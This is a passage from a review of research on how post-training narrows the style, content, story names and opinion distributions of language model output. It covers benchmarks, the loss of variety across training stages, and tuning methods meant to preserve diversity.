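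GPT-4o's four words are all uncommon in English, and a program that wrote average English would use "tapestry" about as rarely as people do. Reinhart and colleagues note that many such words are ordinary in fiction but stand out in a newspaper or research paper. The tuned models' grammar stays dense with nouns, as in academic prose, even when the prompt calls for informal speech. Each habit is normal in some human genre, but the tuned models show both in nearly every genre.

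"Delve" is the best-known of the words associated with chatbots. *Who Accommodates Whom?*, a study of how people and chatbots adapt to each other's language, cites research on biomedical abstracts in which words such as "delves" appeared up to 28 times as often as expected, and treats this as a sign of chatbots' influence on human writing. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people's essays also become more impersonal when models revise them, with fewer pronouns and more adjectives.

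### A style benchmark in English and Czech

Biber also grouped features that tend to occur together into dimensions. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, belong to a dimension that runs from narrative to non-narrative text. Milička and colleagues used these dimensions, six for English and eight for Czech, to build the benchmark in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025).

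Each human text again supplied a 500-word opening and a continuation. For each dimension d, the researchers took the average difference between the human and model continuations and divided it by the standard error of the differences between the two parts of the human texts. They combined the resulting scores b into one number:

B = √(Σ b_d²).

A low B means that the model's continuations differ little in average style from those the human authors wrote.

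In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its average shift was comparable to the shift between the first and second parts of the human texts. The older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on a dimension where nearly all the other models made references too explicit. Most models shifted in similar directions, toward conveying information and away from the involved style of conversation. The tuned Llama failed completely on some texts, which all had almost the same style scores.

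These scores average over all the texts, so a model that was too formal in fiction and too informal in academic writing could still score well. Genre mattered in the comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with a version that simply completes text. The two differed mainly in fiction, while press and academic texts changed little on the two dimensions where the contrast was clearest. The completion version had also been tuned, so this isn't a true comparison with a base model.

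The base models, Llama and davinci-002, failed to produce usable Czech text, so the Czech results can't show what tuning does. They do show that tuned models imitate Czech writing less well than English. Claude 3 Opus had the best Czech score, close to 40 (lower is better), and the worst English scores were only slightly higher. The Czech benchmark has more dimensions and more texts, but these differences would raise a score by only about a third for shifts of the same size.

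Temperature had no systematic effect on style. It strongly affects the variety of words, as earlier sections showed, but most models kept much the same grammatical profile at temperatures of 0 and 1. The prompt mattered more than temperature: with the long set of instructions that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo's English style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with a short prompt.

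Milička and colleagues valued davinci-002 because its training data ends in June 2021, before chatbot text spread across the web. A newer base model may have learned some chatbot habits in pretraining. If so, comparing it with its tuned version would understate how far the writing of both models is from that of people who wrote without chatbots.

### A study that found no reliable difference

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that tuning does not cause the chatbot style. Mahapatra had models answer 15 essay prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work, until each model had produced 1,000 outputs. The study counted 24 surface features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and phrases such as "delve into" and "in conclusion". It then divided each feature's rate in the outputs by its rate in a sample of the training corpus, or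 of a similar corpus when the real one was not public. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in the outputs and the corpus sample.

The study included four base models and their tuned versions.

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
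| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that tuning doesn't make the style worse. The proposed explanation is "context shift". People mostly ask models for explanations, and formal explanatory text has far more headings and lists than a typical document in the corpus. Starting a list also makes further items likely.

A non-significant result from noisy data is weak evidence that two things are equal. The tuned average was higher in three of the four pairs, and in those three it was more than double the base average. Even if it had been higher in all four, a simple sign test would not have reached significance (two-sided p = 0.125).

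The averages are also sensitive to single features and to the choice of reference corpus. Tuned OLMo's score comes mostly from headings, which it used about 2,100 times as often as its reference corpus did, but that corpus contained only about 13 headings. Headings are about 800 times as common in the Pile, the corpus used for the other three pairs. Measured against the Pile, OLMo's ratio for headings would be only about 2.6.

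The base model scored higher in only one pair, Llama 3.1, and about 60% of its average there comes from "delve into". The phrase is so rare in the Pile that roughly 100 uses across 1,000 outputs would explain the ratio. A few looping texts could have supplied many of them, as one text did with "Deborah" in Reinhart and colleagues' study. The base model may also have learned the phrase from chatbot text, since its training data runs to December 2023. Leaving out headings for OLMo and "delve into" for Llama 3.1 would give the tuned model the higher average in all four pairs.

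Different prompts probably explain much of the remaining conflict with the other studies. Mahapatra instructed the base models to write an essay, which pushed them toward formal exposition too. In the matched studies, the base models continued a human opening and followed its style more closely than the tuned models did. The reference texts also differ. The Pile includes computer code, which uses many semicolons, so the finding that models use semicolons at 3% of the corpus rate is weak evidence about their essays. Human essays on the same 15 topics would have been a better reference.

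The choice of features also matters, because counting headings and stock phrases can miss the grammatical changes that Reinhart and colleagues found. Even apart from this, the study has too few pairs and its averages are too unstable to count as evidence against an effect of tuning. Its explanation still accounts for part of the style, since any model uses more headings and lists when asked to explain something than when asked to continue a novel.

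### Predicting human text

Researchers can also give a model human text and measure how much probability it assigns to each word. This catches different failures than testing the model's own writing does. For example, a model that always wrote the same excellent human essay might pass as human to a detector, but it would assign almost no probability to other people's essays.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, ran this test on Llama 2 and OLMo base models and on versions tuned with human feedback. The texts included web pages, Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with assistants. The tuned models were consistently worse than their base models at predicting the texts, even the assistant conversations, which resemble the data used for tuning. They were still worse after the researchers trained both kinds of model further on the same kinds of text. Skobelev and colleagues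 restored the right variety of survey answers through fine-tuning, but those answers were single letters.

Tuned models seem to be confident mainly when they write in their own style. When they continued their own text, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for base models. On human text, the tuned models were slightly less certain than the base models. Lowering a base model's temperature would have made it more confident on both kinds of text, so sharpening alone can't explain this result.

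Tuned models' answers to the same prompt also shared long passages. Li and colleagues collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, adjusting the sampling so that base and tuned models had similar variety in short phrases. On average, the tuned model's most common run of ten words or tokens appeared in 60% of its answers to a prompt. The shared passages tended to come in the same order, with more varied text between them, while base-model answers had no such shared structure. Li and colleagues suggest that this predictability is necessary to keep a long answer coherent, but their experiments don't show this.

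*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found the same asymmetry. Tuned models predicted their own output very well and human dialogue much less well. Base models predicted both about equally well, as one would expect if their output resembled human dialogue.

Tuned models predict people's choices better than base models in some settings and worse in others. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested 120 pairs of models on more than 10,000 human decisions in games. Base models predicted choices better in repeated bargaining and negotiation, by a margin of nearly 10 to 1. Tuned models did better in one-shot textbook games and choices between lotteries, where people's choices are more likely to match normative theory. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026)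 found that base models matched human responses better in almost every direct comparison. These studies concern choices rather than prose, but they suggest that tuning moves a model toward what people ought to do, which sometimes matches what they actually do.

### Can prompting restore the range?

If tuned models have merely settled on a default style, users should be able to get a different one by asking. Early evidence was discouraging. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examined 4,374 stories by three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write from different authors' perspectives. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT varies its style between genres less than people do, and that prompting reduced some of the differences only marginally.

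Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six widely used models available in January 2026 to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. For each attempt, the model saw three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had to write a new review of a different kind of product. They used two prompts, one with minimal instructions and a detailed one that described what to look for in the person's style and told the model not to copy.

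The researchers scored the results with a program that converts a text's style into a list of numbers, which let them measure the distance between two texts. The distance averaged 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between reviews by different people. An imitation counted as successful if its distance from the person's real reviews was below 0.265, the value that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

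Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did. The detailed prompt made little difference for most models, raising Claude's rate from 2% to 3% and lowering Grok's from 3% to zero.

Gemini's success came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 exact sentence matches with the examples under the simple prompt and 690 under the detailed one, which forbade copying. The reviewers' own texts had only 58 such matches between one set of three reviews and another. Claude's reviews had fewer matches than the reviewers' own texts, so its few successes look more like real imitation.

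The four models other than Gemini and Claude wrote reviews at average distances of about 0.44 to 0.49 from their targets. Two randomly chosen reviewers are typically closer to each other than that. The researchers had also made the task easier by choosing people with unusually consistent styles, and most models did better with the most consistent of them.

The study did not include base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the failures. It also had no human imitators, who might have struggled with only three examples. Some of the distance may come from typography. When Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to tell the six models and people apart by their words, the most useful features included "I've", "don't" and "you're", each listed twice, probably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If apostrophes also affected the style measure,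 the models may write somewhat more like their targets than the scores suggest.

Prompting seems to recover variety of content more easily than variety of style. When Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several answers at once, the models' stories and jokes became much more varied in meaning. Reinhart and colleagues gave their models 500 words of text and told them to match its style, but the tuned models still wrote in their own way.

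### A distinct style with predictable content

On this evidence, tuned models write in a distinct style that is less typical of human writing than base-model prose. The main exceptions are short phrases and content, where tuned models can be very conventional. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models used "one of the most" 2,787 times, compared with 870 times in the human texts, and had a smaller vocabulary. Because a model can overuse both a stock phrase and a rare word like "tapestry", a single scale from common to unusual doesn't describe its writing well.

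A similar split appears in conversation. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) compared how models and people replied to the same remarks. Base models' replies stayed closer in meaning to the previous remark than human replies did, and tuning widened this gap in all five pairs of base and tuned Llama and Gemma models with complete results. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap grew from 0.034 to 0.065 on the study's similarity measure. But in three of the five pairs, the tuned model repeated fewer of the other speaker's words than the base model did.

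There is less evidence that the content is typical of *people*. The shared passages that Li and colleagues found show that a tuned model repeats its own points, but human writers might have chosen different ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare the points in many human and model answers to the same question.

Language models also differ from one another in style, which counts against the idea that they all write the average of the internet. If they did, models trained on similar web pages should be hard to tell apart. When Gupta and Ishihara's classifiers had to attribute reviews to one of six models or to human writers, they were right about 87% of the time, although differences in apostrophes may have helped. A linguist likewise argued in Scientific American in July 2025 that chatbots have idiolects, or personal ways of using language, and may do more than average or mirror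 their training data.

The base model may already be capable of the tuned model's style. Li and colleagues trained simple programs to predict upcoming words from a model's internal activity. The programs predicted the tuned model's text from the base model's activity better than they predicted the base model's text from the tuned model's activity. This fits Samanta and colleagues' finding that a tuned model's random choices resemble those its base model makes after certain openings. Tuning may affect prose similarly, by taking a style the base model used only in some contexts and making it the default in nearly all of them.

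## Tracing the loss of variety through the stages of training

Comparing a base model with its final tuned version shows how much variety tuning removed, but not which stage removed it. Most companies release at most those two versions. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes checkpoints (copies saved after each training stage) for its OLMo and Tülu models, and for OLMo 3 it publishes the training data too. Researchers can measure variety after each stage and search the data for whatever the final model keeps repeating.

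### Early studies blamed different stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made an early systematic comparison of models trained with RLHF and models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They used versions of LLaMA 7B trained to summarise Reddit posts or follow instructions, sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts, and measured variety in wording, meaning and logic. The RLHF models gave much less varied outputs for the same prompt, although they performed better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Because the comparison began with fine-tuned models, it did not measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

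*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) distinguished the variety of next-token predictions from the variety of whole outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. For reasoning tasks, *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025) traced the loss of variety to supervised fine-tuning. Models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in several attempts, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse this.

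Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how many plausible next tokens a model has at each step. Their measure, the branching factor, converts the average entropy per token into a number of equally likely options. The earlier weather example, with an entropy of 1.49 bits, has a branching factor of 2^1.49, or 2.8. Llama base models typically had two to five times the branching factor of their tuned versions. At the start of an answer, the branching factor could be ten times lower after tuning, falling from about 12 to 1.2.

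Decoding settings matter less when so few options are left. When Yang and colleagues loosened the settings on a set of science and mathematics questions, the base Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The branching factor also tended to fall over the course of an answer in both base and tuned models, so tuning does not cause all of the narrowing.

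Yang and colleagues then measured the branching factor after each stage of training on a story-writing task, and found that the stage that reduced it most varied between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and direct preference optimization by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference optimization reduced it more, by 25.6% against 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning. In another family of models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either direct preference optimization or RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. A variant that kept collecting new preferences on the model's latest outputs lowered it less.

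Even a branching factor of 1.2 would allow about 6 × 10^23 equally likely texts of 300 tokens. These texts might differ only in wording, so researchers also need to compare their meanings.

### Three versions of OLMo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety across 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters and descended from the same base model.

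The checkpoints belong to three lineages. The Think models reason at length before answering, and learned to do so from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models answer directly, and learned from about 2.2 million examples drawn from more varied sources, including several GPT models. Both lineages then went through direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning.

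Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, covering summarising, programming, reasoning, following instructions, writing stories and discussing contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. They used a separate program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured variety mainly by the average distance between these lists. The table gives each stage's effect in percentage points, with the base model's variety set to 100%.

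| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct lineage started from the Think checkpoint that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of its variety left, and supervised fine-tuning on the Instruct examples raised this to 62%. Skobelev and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety toward the target. The −38 for Instruct therefore does not show what the Instruct examples would do to a base model.

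Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss in the Think lineage to its narrow data, since two related models wrote all the answers. This is plausible, but the Instruct set also differs from the Think set in leaving out the reasoning and including examples of calling software tools. A cleaner test would be to train copies of one base model on the same prompts and vary only the number of models that wrote the answers.

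They did test one alternative explanation, that reasoning before answering makes the answers alike. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 32% on hard mathematics and programming tasks, but the variety of answers barely changed on nearly all tasks.

The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety partly because they had changed less. They solved 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and a language model rated their stories no higher than the base model's. The kind of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for working code kept 88%. None of these models was trained with a KL penalty, so a model can keep its variety without one.

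### More varied words, less varied meaning

Wording stayed as varied or became more varied while meaning narrowed. On story prompts, the Think models' score for word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. GX-Chen and colleagues saw a smaller change in the same direction in the experiment described earlier. Across all the tasks, 16 answers from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 completely different ones, and 16 from the finished Think or Instruct model to about 1.8.

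The base model's results may exaggerate this contrast. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0 for it. Base models repeat themselves at low temperatures, which would lower this one's score for word variety. Its stories could also score higher for variety in meaning because they wander off the subject, since two rambling stories have little in common. A language model judge rated the tuned models' stories above the base model's more than 97% of the time, so some of the lost variety was probably not worth keeping.

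Another of their measures checks whether sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other. By this measure, the claims in the tuned models' stories were still distinct. The 16 stories may have had similar themes and tone but different plots.

The Think models lost the most variety on questions about values (78%) and common misconceptions (79%). Karouzos and colleagues point out that their measures cannot show which points of view disappeared. A model could phrase one opinion in many ways, or express several opinions in similar language.

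### How much of the loss is wrong answers?

A model that makes fewer mistakes will give less varied answers, because a problem usually has more wrong answers than right ones. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all answers and then among only the correct ones. If variety fell by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, they would count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors.

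| Task | Share of the loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The removal of wrong answers accounted for most of the loss of variety in HumanEval programs, but less than half of it in IFEval. The programming figures may be too low, because the researchers found that the Think models' correct programs were more uniform in structure than those of the base and RL-Zero models.

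When a model's correct answers become less varied, repeated attempts become less useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many answers and take the most frequent one. On the school mathematics problems, doing this with 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4, though the Think model had only 7 points left to gain. An algebra test gives a fairer comparison because two of the models both started at about 49% accuracy. The RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, gained 15 points, while the Think model with its reasoning turned off gained 7.

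### Did tuning create the sameness or bring it out?

Karouzos and colleagues look to the tuning data for the cause of the lost variety. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that a model probably acquires its tendency toward certain answers in pretraining, and that tuning brings out this tendency.

They first gave four open models 100 open-ended prompts from the Infinity-Chat collection, 50 times each. The table shows the average similarity in meaning between answers to the same prompt, where 1 is the maximum.

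| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and nearly the same prompts had the most uniform answers at each stage. Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases in similarity as modest, which understates the change in the Tülu models. If the remaining difference between answers is measured as 1 minus each similarity figure, the later stages removed about a third of it in the Tülu models, compared with 13% to 20% in the OLMo models.

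The table also cannot show at which stage of training the answers became similar. It leaves out the base models, which need special prompts to produce usable answers, and it uses prompts already known to elicit similar answers.

**Adding metaphors to the training data.** Fortier and colleagues next fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, all in the form "X is a Y". None of the metaphors was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Even so, when they asked the fine-tuned model for 100 metaphors on each topic, it usually called time a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average, the most common metaphor for a topic made up 39% of the answers.

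They then added one metaphor per topic to the training data and repeated the training. When the added metaphor used the model's most common comparison, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. When it used the sixth most common, that comparison reached only 1% to 12%. The researchers also tried odd comparisons with food, such as "Time is a sandwich", but the model did not start using any of them, even after 14 passes through the training data.

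Tuning can introduce a preference as well as amplify one, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify. In another of their experiments, the model learned to use the sandwich metaphor when they put five to seven copies of it in the data. Seven copies are less than 1% of the examples in this small training set, and a company's tuning data, with millions of examples, could easily repeat a pattern more often than that. The experiments do show that a model picks up a familiar comparison from much less training than an odd one.

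Finally, the researchers tested whether a prompt alone could make base models repetitive. With the plain prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers were fairly varied. When "Sure! Happy to help." was added in front, the base Llama called time a river in 87% of its answers, and the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 called it a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The effect was weaker for the other four topics, where the most common metaphors each made up 16% to 56% of the answers.

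Examples in the prompt could push a base model toward common answers or away from them. "River" and "thief" made up 99% of the base Llama's answers about time when the prompt contained three well-known metaphors, but only 29% when it contained three less conventional ones.

Yang and colleagues found something similar when the base Llama 3 70B answered questions with help from a small tuned model, which supplied a single word whenever the base model was unsure how to continue. Most of these words came near the start of the answer, and the branching factor then dropped. Samanta and colleagues likewise found that the opening words had a strong effect on base models making random choices.

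Two things weaken the case that pretraining fixed the favourites. The base and fine-tuned versions of Llama had the same favourite for only two of the five topics, time and doubt. For nostalgia, the base model's favourite was a time machine and the fine-tuned model's was a photograph. The base models may have picked up some of their sameness from chatbot text on the web, where answers often follow phrases like "Sure! Happy to help." Repeating the test on a base model with older training data, such as davinci-002, would help to settle whether they did.

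### A lighthouse keeper named Elias

We can test both explanations on a recurring story pattern. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five short prompts such as "Write a story." The word "lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. At least one word from a list of eleven, including these two and "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "baker", appeared in 88.3%.

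The models tended towards different names and subjects. The name "Elias" came mainly from Gemini, "Mara" from GPT and "Elara" from OLMo, while Claude wrote about lighthouses more than any of the others.

Because OLMo 3's data is public, Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of the pattern. The table shows how often five of the words occur per million words.

| Word | Published novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in tuning data | OLMo 3's own stories |
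|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

The tuning data is a plausible source for the name "Elara", which is 90 times as common in that data as in the pretraining fiction. But the name is also about 60 times as common in OLMo 3's stories as in the tuning stories. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the tuning stories as in the pretraining fiction, and "keeper" is less common, yet both are very frequent in OLMo 3's stories.

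Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the tuning data, or about 4%, contain any of the eleven words. Even that figure overstates how common the pattern is, because a story about an ordinary baker or mayor also counts. For comparison, the words appear in at most 1.4% of 272,600 amateur stories from Reddit.

A model that reproduced its tuning stories would use these words in about 4% of its own stories, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. A latent preference could explain the lighthouse, since the base version of Qwen3 compared hope to a lighthouse 34% of the time in Fortier and colleagues' tests. It is a less convincing explanation for "Elara", a name that is rare in pretraining fiction but common in tuning stories.

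The best explanation may be that the tuning data supplies some of the names and another part of the training makes them dominant. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which appear in many of the tuning stories. If a model learned to avoid nine-tenths of the stories but none of the 3,053, those 3,053 would make up about 39% of the remaining stories, and sharpening could raise that share further.

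The figures for each stage are consistent with this. The eleven words appear in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. But these figures show only a correlation. To show that the 3,053 stories cause the pattern, researchers would have to remove them, retrain the model and see whether Elias disappears.

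Tuned models probably wrote many of these stories. Karouzos and colleagues describe how the Think lineage was trained on answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If developers train their models on one another's output, this could help explain why models from four organisations use the same set of names. The pattern would then have begun in some earlier model, and OLMo's data cannot show how.

### What happens when users ban the favourite names

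If removing the 3,053 stories did get rid of the name Elias, another name might replace it. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested a milder form of removal on 20 models, which wrote 44,782 stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, the chance that two randomly chosen characters from a model's stories had the same name averaged 7.3%.

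When a model was given a list of its 20 most frequent names and told not to use them, those names nearly vanished, but new ones began to repeat. Gemma 3, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. The ban still reduced the chance of a shared name to about 1.6%, nearly all of it due to new names. The new names were also less realistic. The share of characters in English stories whose names appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%.

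Similarly, a version of Gemma 3 fine-tuned to avoid a list of overused words and names used those names less but other names more. Tuning data may therefore influence *which* names a model overuses, while the tendency to overuse some names may have a more general cause.

A more elaborate method reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4%. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names. A program rejects sets with names that are already too common in the model's stories. This method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Three people compared some of the stories blind and showed no statistically significant preference against the new method, but each comparison had only a dozen pairs and could have missed a real difference.

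### Tuning methods that try to keep variety

Developers can also try to preserve variety during tuning, for instance by changing the training examples. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes Spectrum Tuning, which trains a model on diverse valid outputs. The reasoning is the same as for fine-tuning on human survey answers, which restored the spread of those answers in the experiments described earlier.

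Another option is to change which answers preference tuning rewards. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that developers usually evaluate models on the quality of their responses, which ignores any loss of variety. It proposes choosing preferred answers for rarity as well as quality. Suppose a model writes ten metaphors for time, eight about rivers, a good one about a museum and a bad one about a sandwich. Choosing a rare answer from among the good ones would reward the museum metaphor, whereas ordinary preference tuning might reward the best river metaphor.

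Such a rule needs a reliable measure of variety. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research showing that common measures give shorter texts higher scores, so a model could seem more varied just because its answers had become shorter. They also note that retraining requires access to the model's weights and has to be repeated for each new version. They report that the method used on Gemma 3 suppressed about 90% of the targeted wording with less than a 1% loss in quality. Those figures do not count the other wording that became common in its place.

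A third approach sets the desired mix of answers directly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, developed it after studying the effects of tuning that favours one side of a disagreement. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to put personal choice or the group first. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions well before finishing one pass through the training data.

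With more training, whether by supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization or RLHF, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. Most of the failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognise the views restored much of the lost ability and left its default answers mostly unchanged. A model with a narrow default can therefore still express other views, but strong one-sided tuning can damage that ability too.

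Their remedy, stance-distribution matching, lets the developer decide how often each view should appear. If ordinary preference tuning would produce view A 98% of the time and view B 2%, and the developer wants 60% and 40%, an exact match would multiply the probability of every A answer by 0.60/0.98 and of every B answer by 0.40/0.02. Answers that express the same view would keep their relative probabilities.

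This lowers the average reward whenever raters prefer one view on average. In the earlier example of raters who split 60 to 40, A's reward was 0.41 higher than B's, so reducing A's share from 98% to 60% would lower the average reward by 0.38 × 0.41, or about 0.16. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the method increased reward on one value dimension while bringing the mix of views on another closer to its target. It relies on a language model to judge which view each answer expresses, and on the developer to choose the target. To represent a particular population, the developer first has to find out how its members would answer.

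## Comparing model answers with human survey answers

Opinion surveys measure how often people give each answer to a question, but nobody can measure the variation among all the essays or stories people might write on a subject. If 40% of a representative sample worry "a great deal" about crime, 30% "a fair amount", 20% "not much" and 10% "not at all", a model that represents those people should give each answer in the same proportion.

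Researchers measure how a model's answers are split among a question's options in three main ways. They can read the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters, ask the question many times and count the answers, or ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. These methods can give very different results for the same model, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

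Survey options often have an order, which total variation distance ignores. Many studies therefore also use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away. The total variation distance is 1 for both models.

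### The first large comparison

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public and of 60 groups within it. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of US surveys by the Pew Research Center, and took each model's answers from the probabilities it gave to the option letters. For a question with N options, a model's score was 1 − W/(N − 1), where W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's and the humans' answer distributions, so a perfect match scored 1.

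Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the models. OpenAI's tuned models were further from the public than its base models. The base models were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, educated and well-paid people.

The tuned model text-davinci-003 matched both very liberal and very conservative people less well than the base model davinci did, and the gap was larger for conservatives. Davinci scored 0.768 for very liberal people and 0.772 for very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.711 and 0.661.

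One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers resembled liberal and moderate opinion with the most common views exaggerated. For instance, it expressed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues point out that comparing only the most common answers would have made this model look highly representative of Democrats.

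Tuning did not always have this effect. AI21's tuned model scored 0.804 for moderates, almost the same as the untuned version's 0.810, and the groups it matched best were similar to those the base models matched best. Most models matched a group slightly better when told to answer as one of its members, but they still represented some groups better than others.

The scoring also favours models that spread their answers evenly. In the crime example, a model that gave each option 25% would score 0.83, and one that always gave the most common answer would score 0.67. The smallest base model, ada, had the highest score for every political and income group. This may be due more to how evenly it spread its answers than to what it had learned about American opinion.

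### SimBench

A later benchmark deals with this problem by giving an even split a score of zero. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, converted 20 datasets to one multiple-choice format and tested 45 models. The datasets cover opinions, moral dilemmas, choices between lotteries, personality tests and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes the people whose answers the model should match, such as online workers in the United States. The score is

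S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even split)),

where TVD is the total variation distance. A perfect match scores 100, and a model further from people than an even split is has a negative score. In the earlier film example, an even split over the six scores would be at a distance of 0.30 from people. The narrowed and moved models were both at 0.40, so each would score −33.

The formula is undefined when people's answers split evenly, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average distance for the whole dataset.

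Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. The results include 13 pairs of base and tuned models. Tuning raised the overall score in seven of the eight pairs with at least 12 billion parameters and lowered it in all five smaller pairs. For the OLMo 2 models, the results also show the effect of each stage of training:

| OLMo 2 model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Final |
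|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
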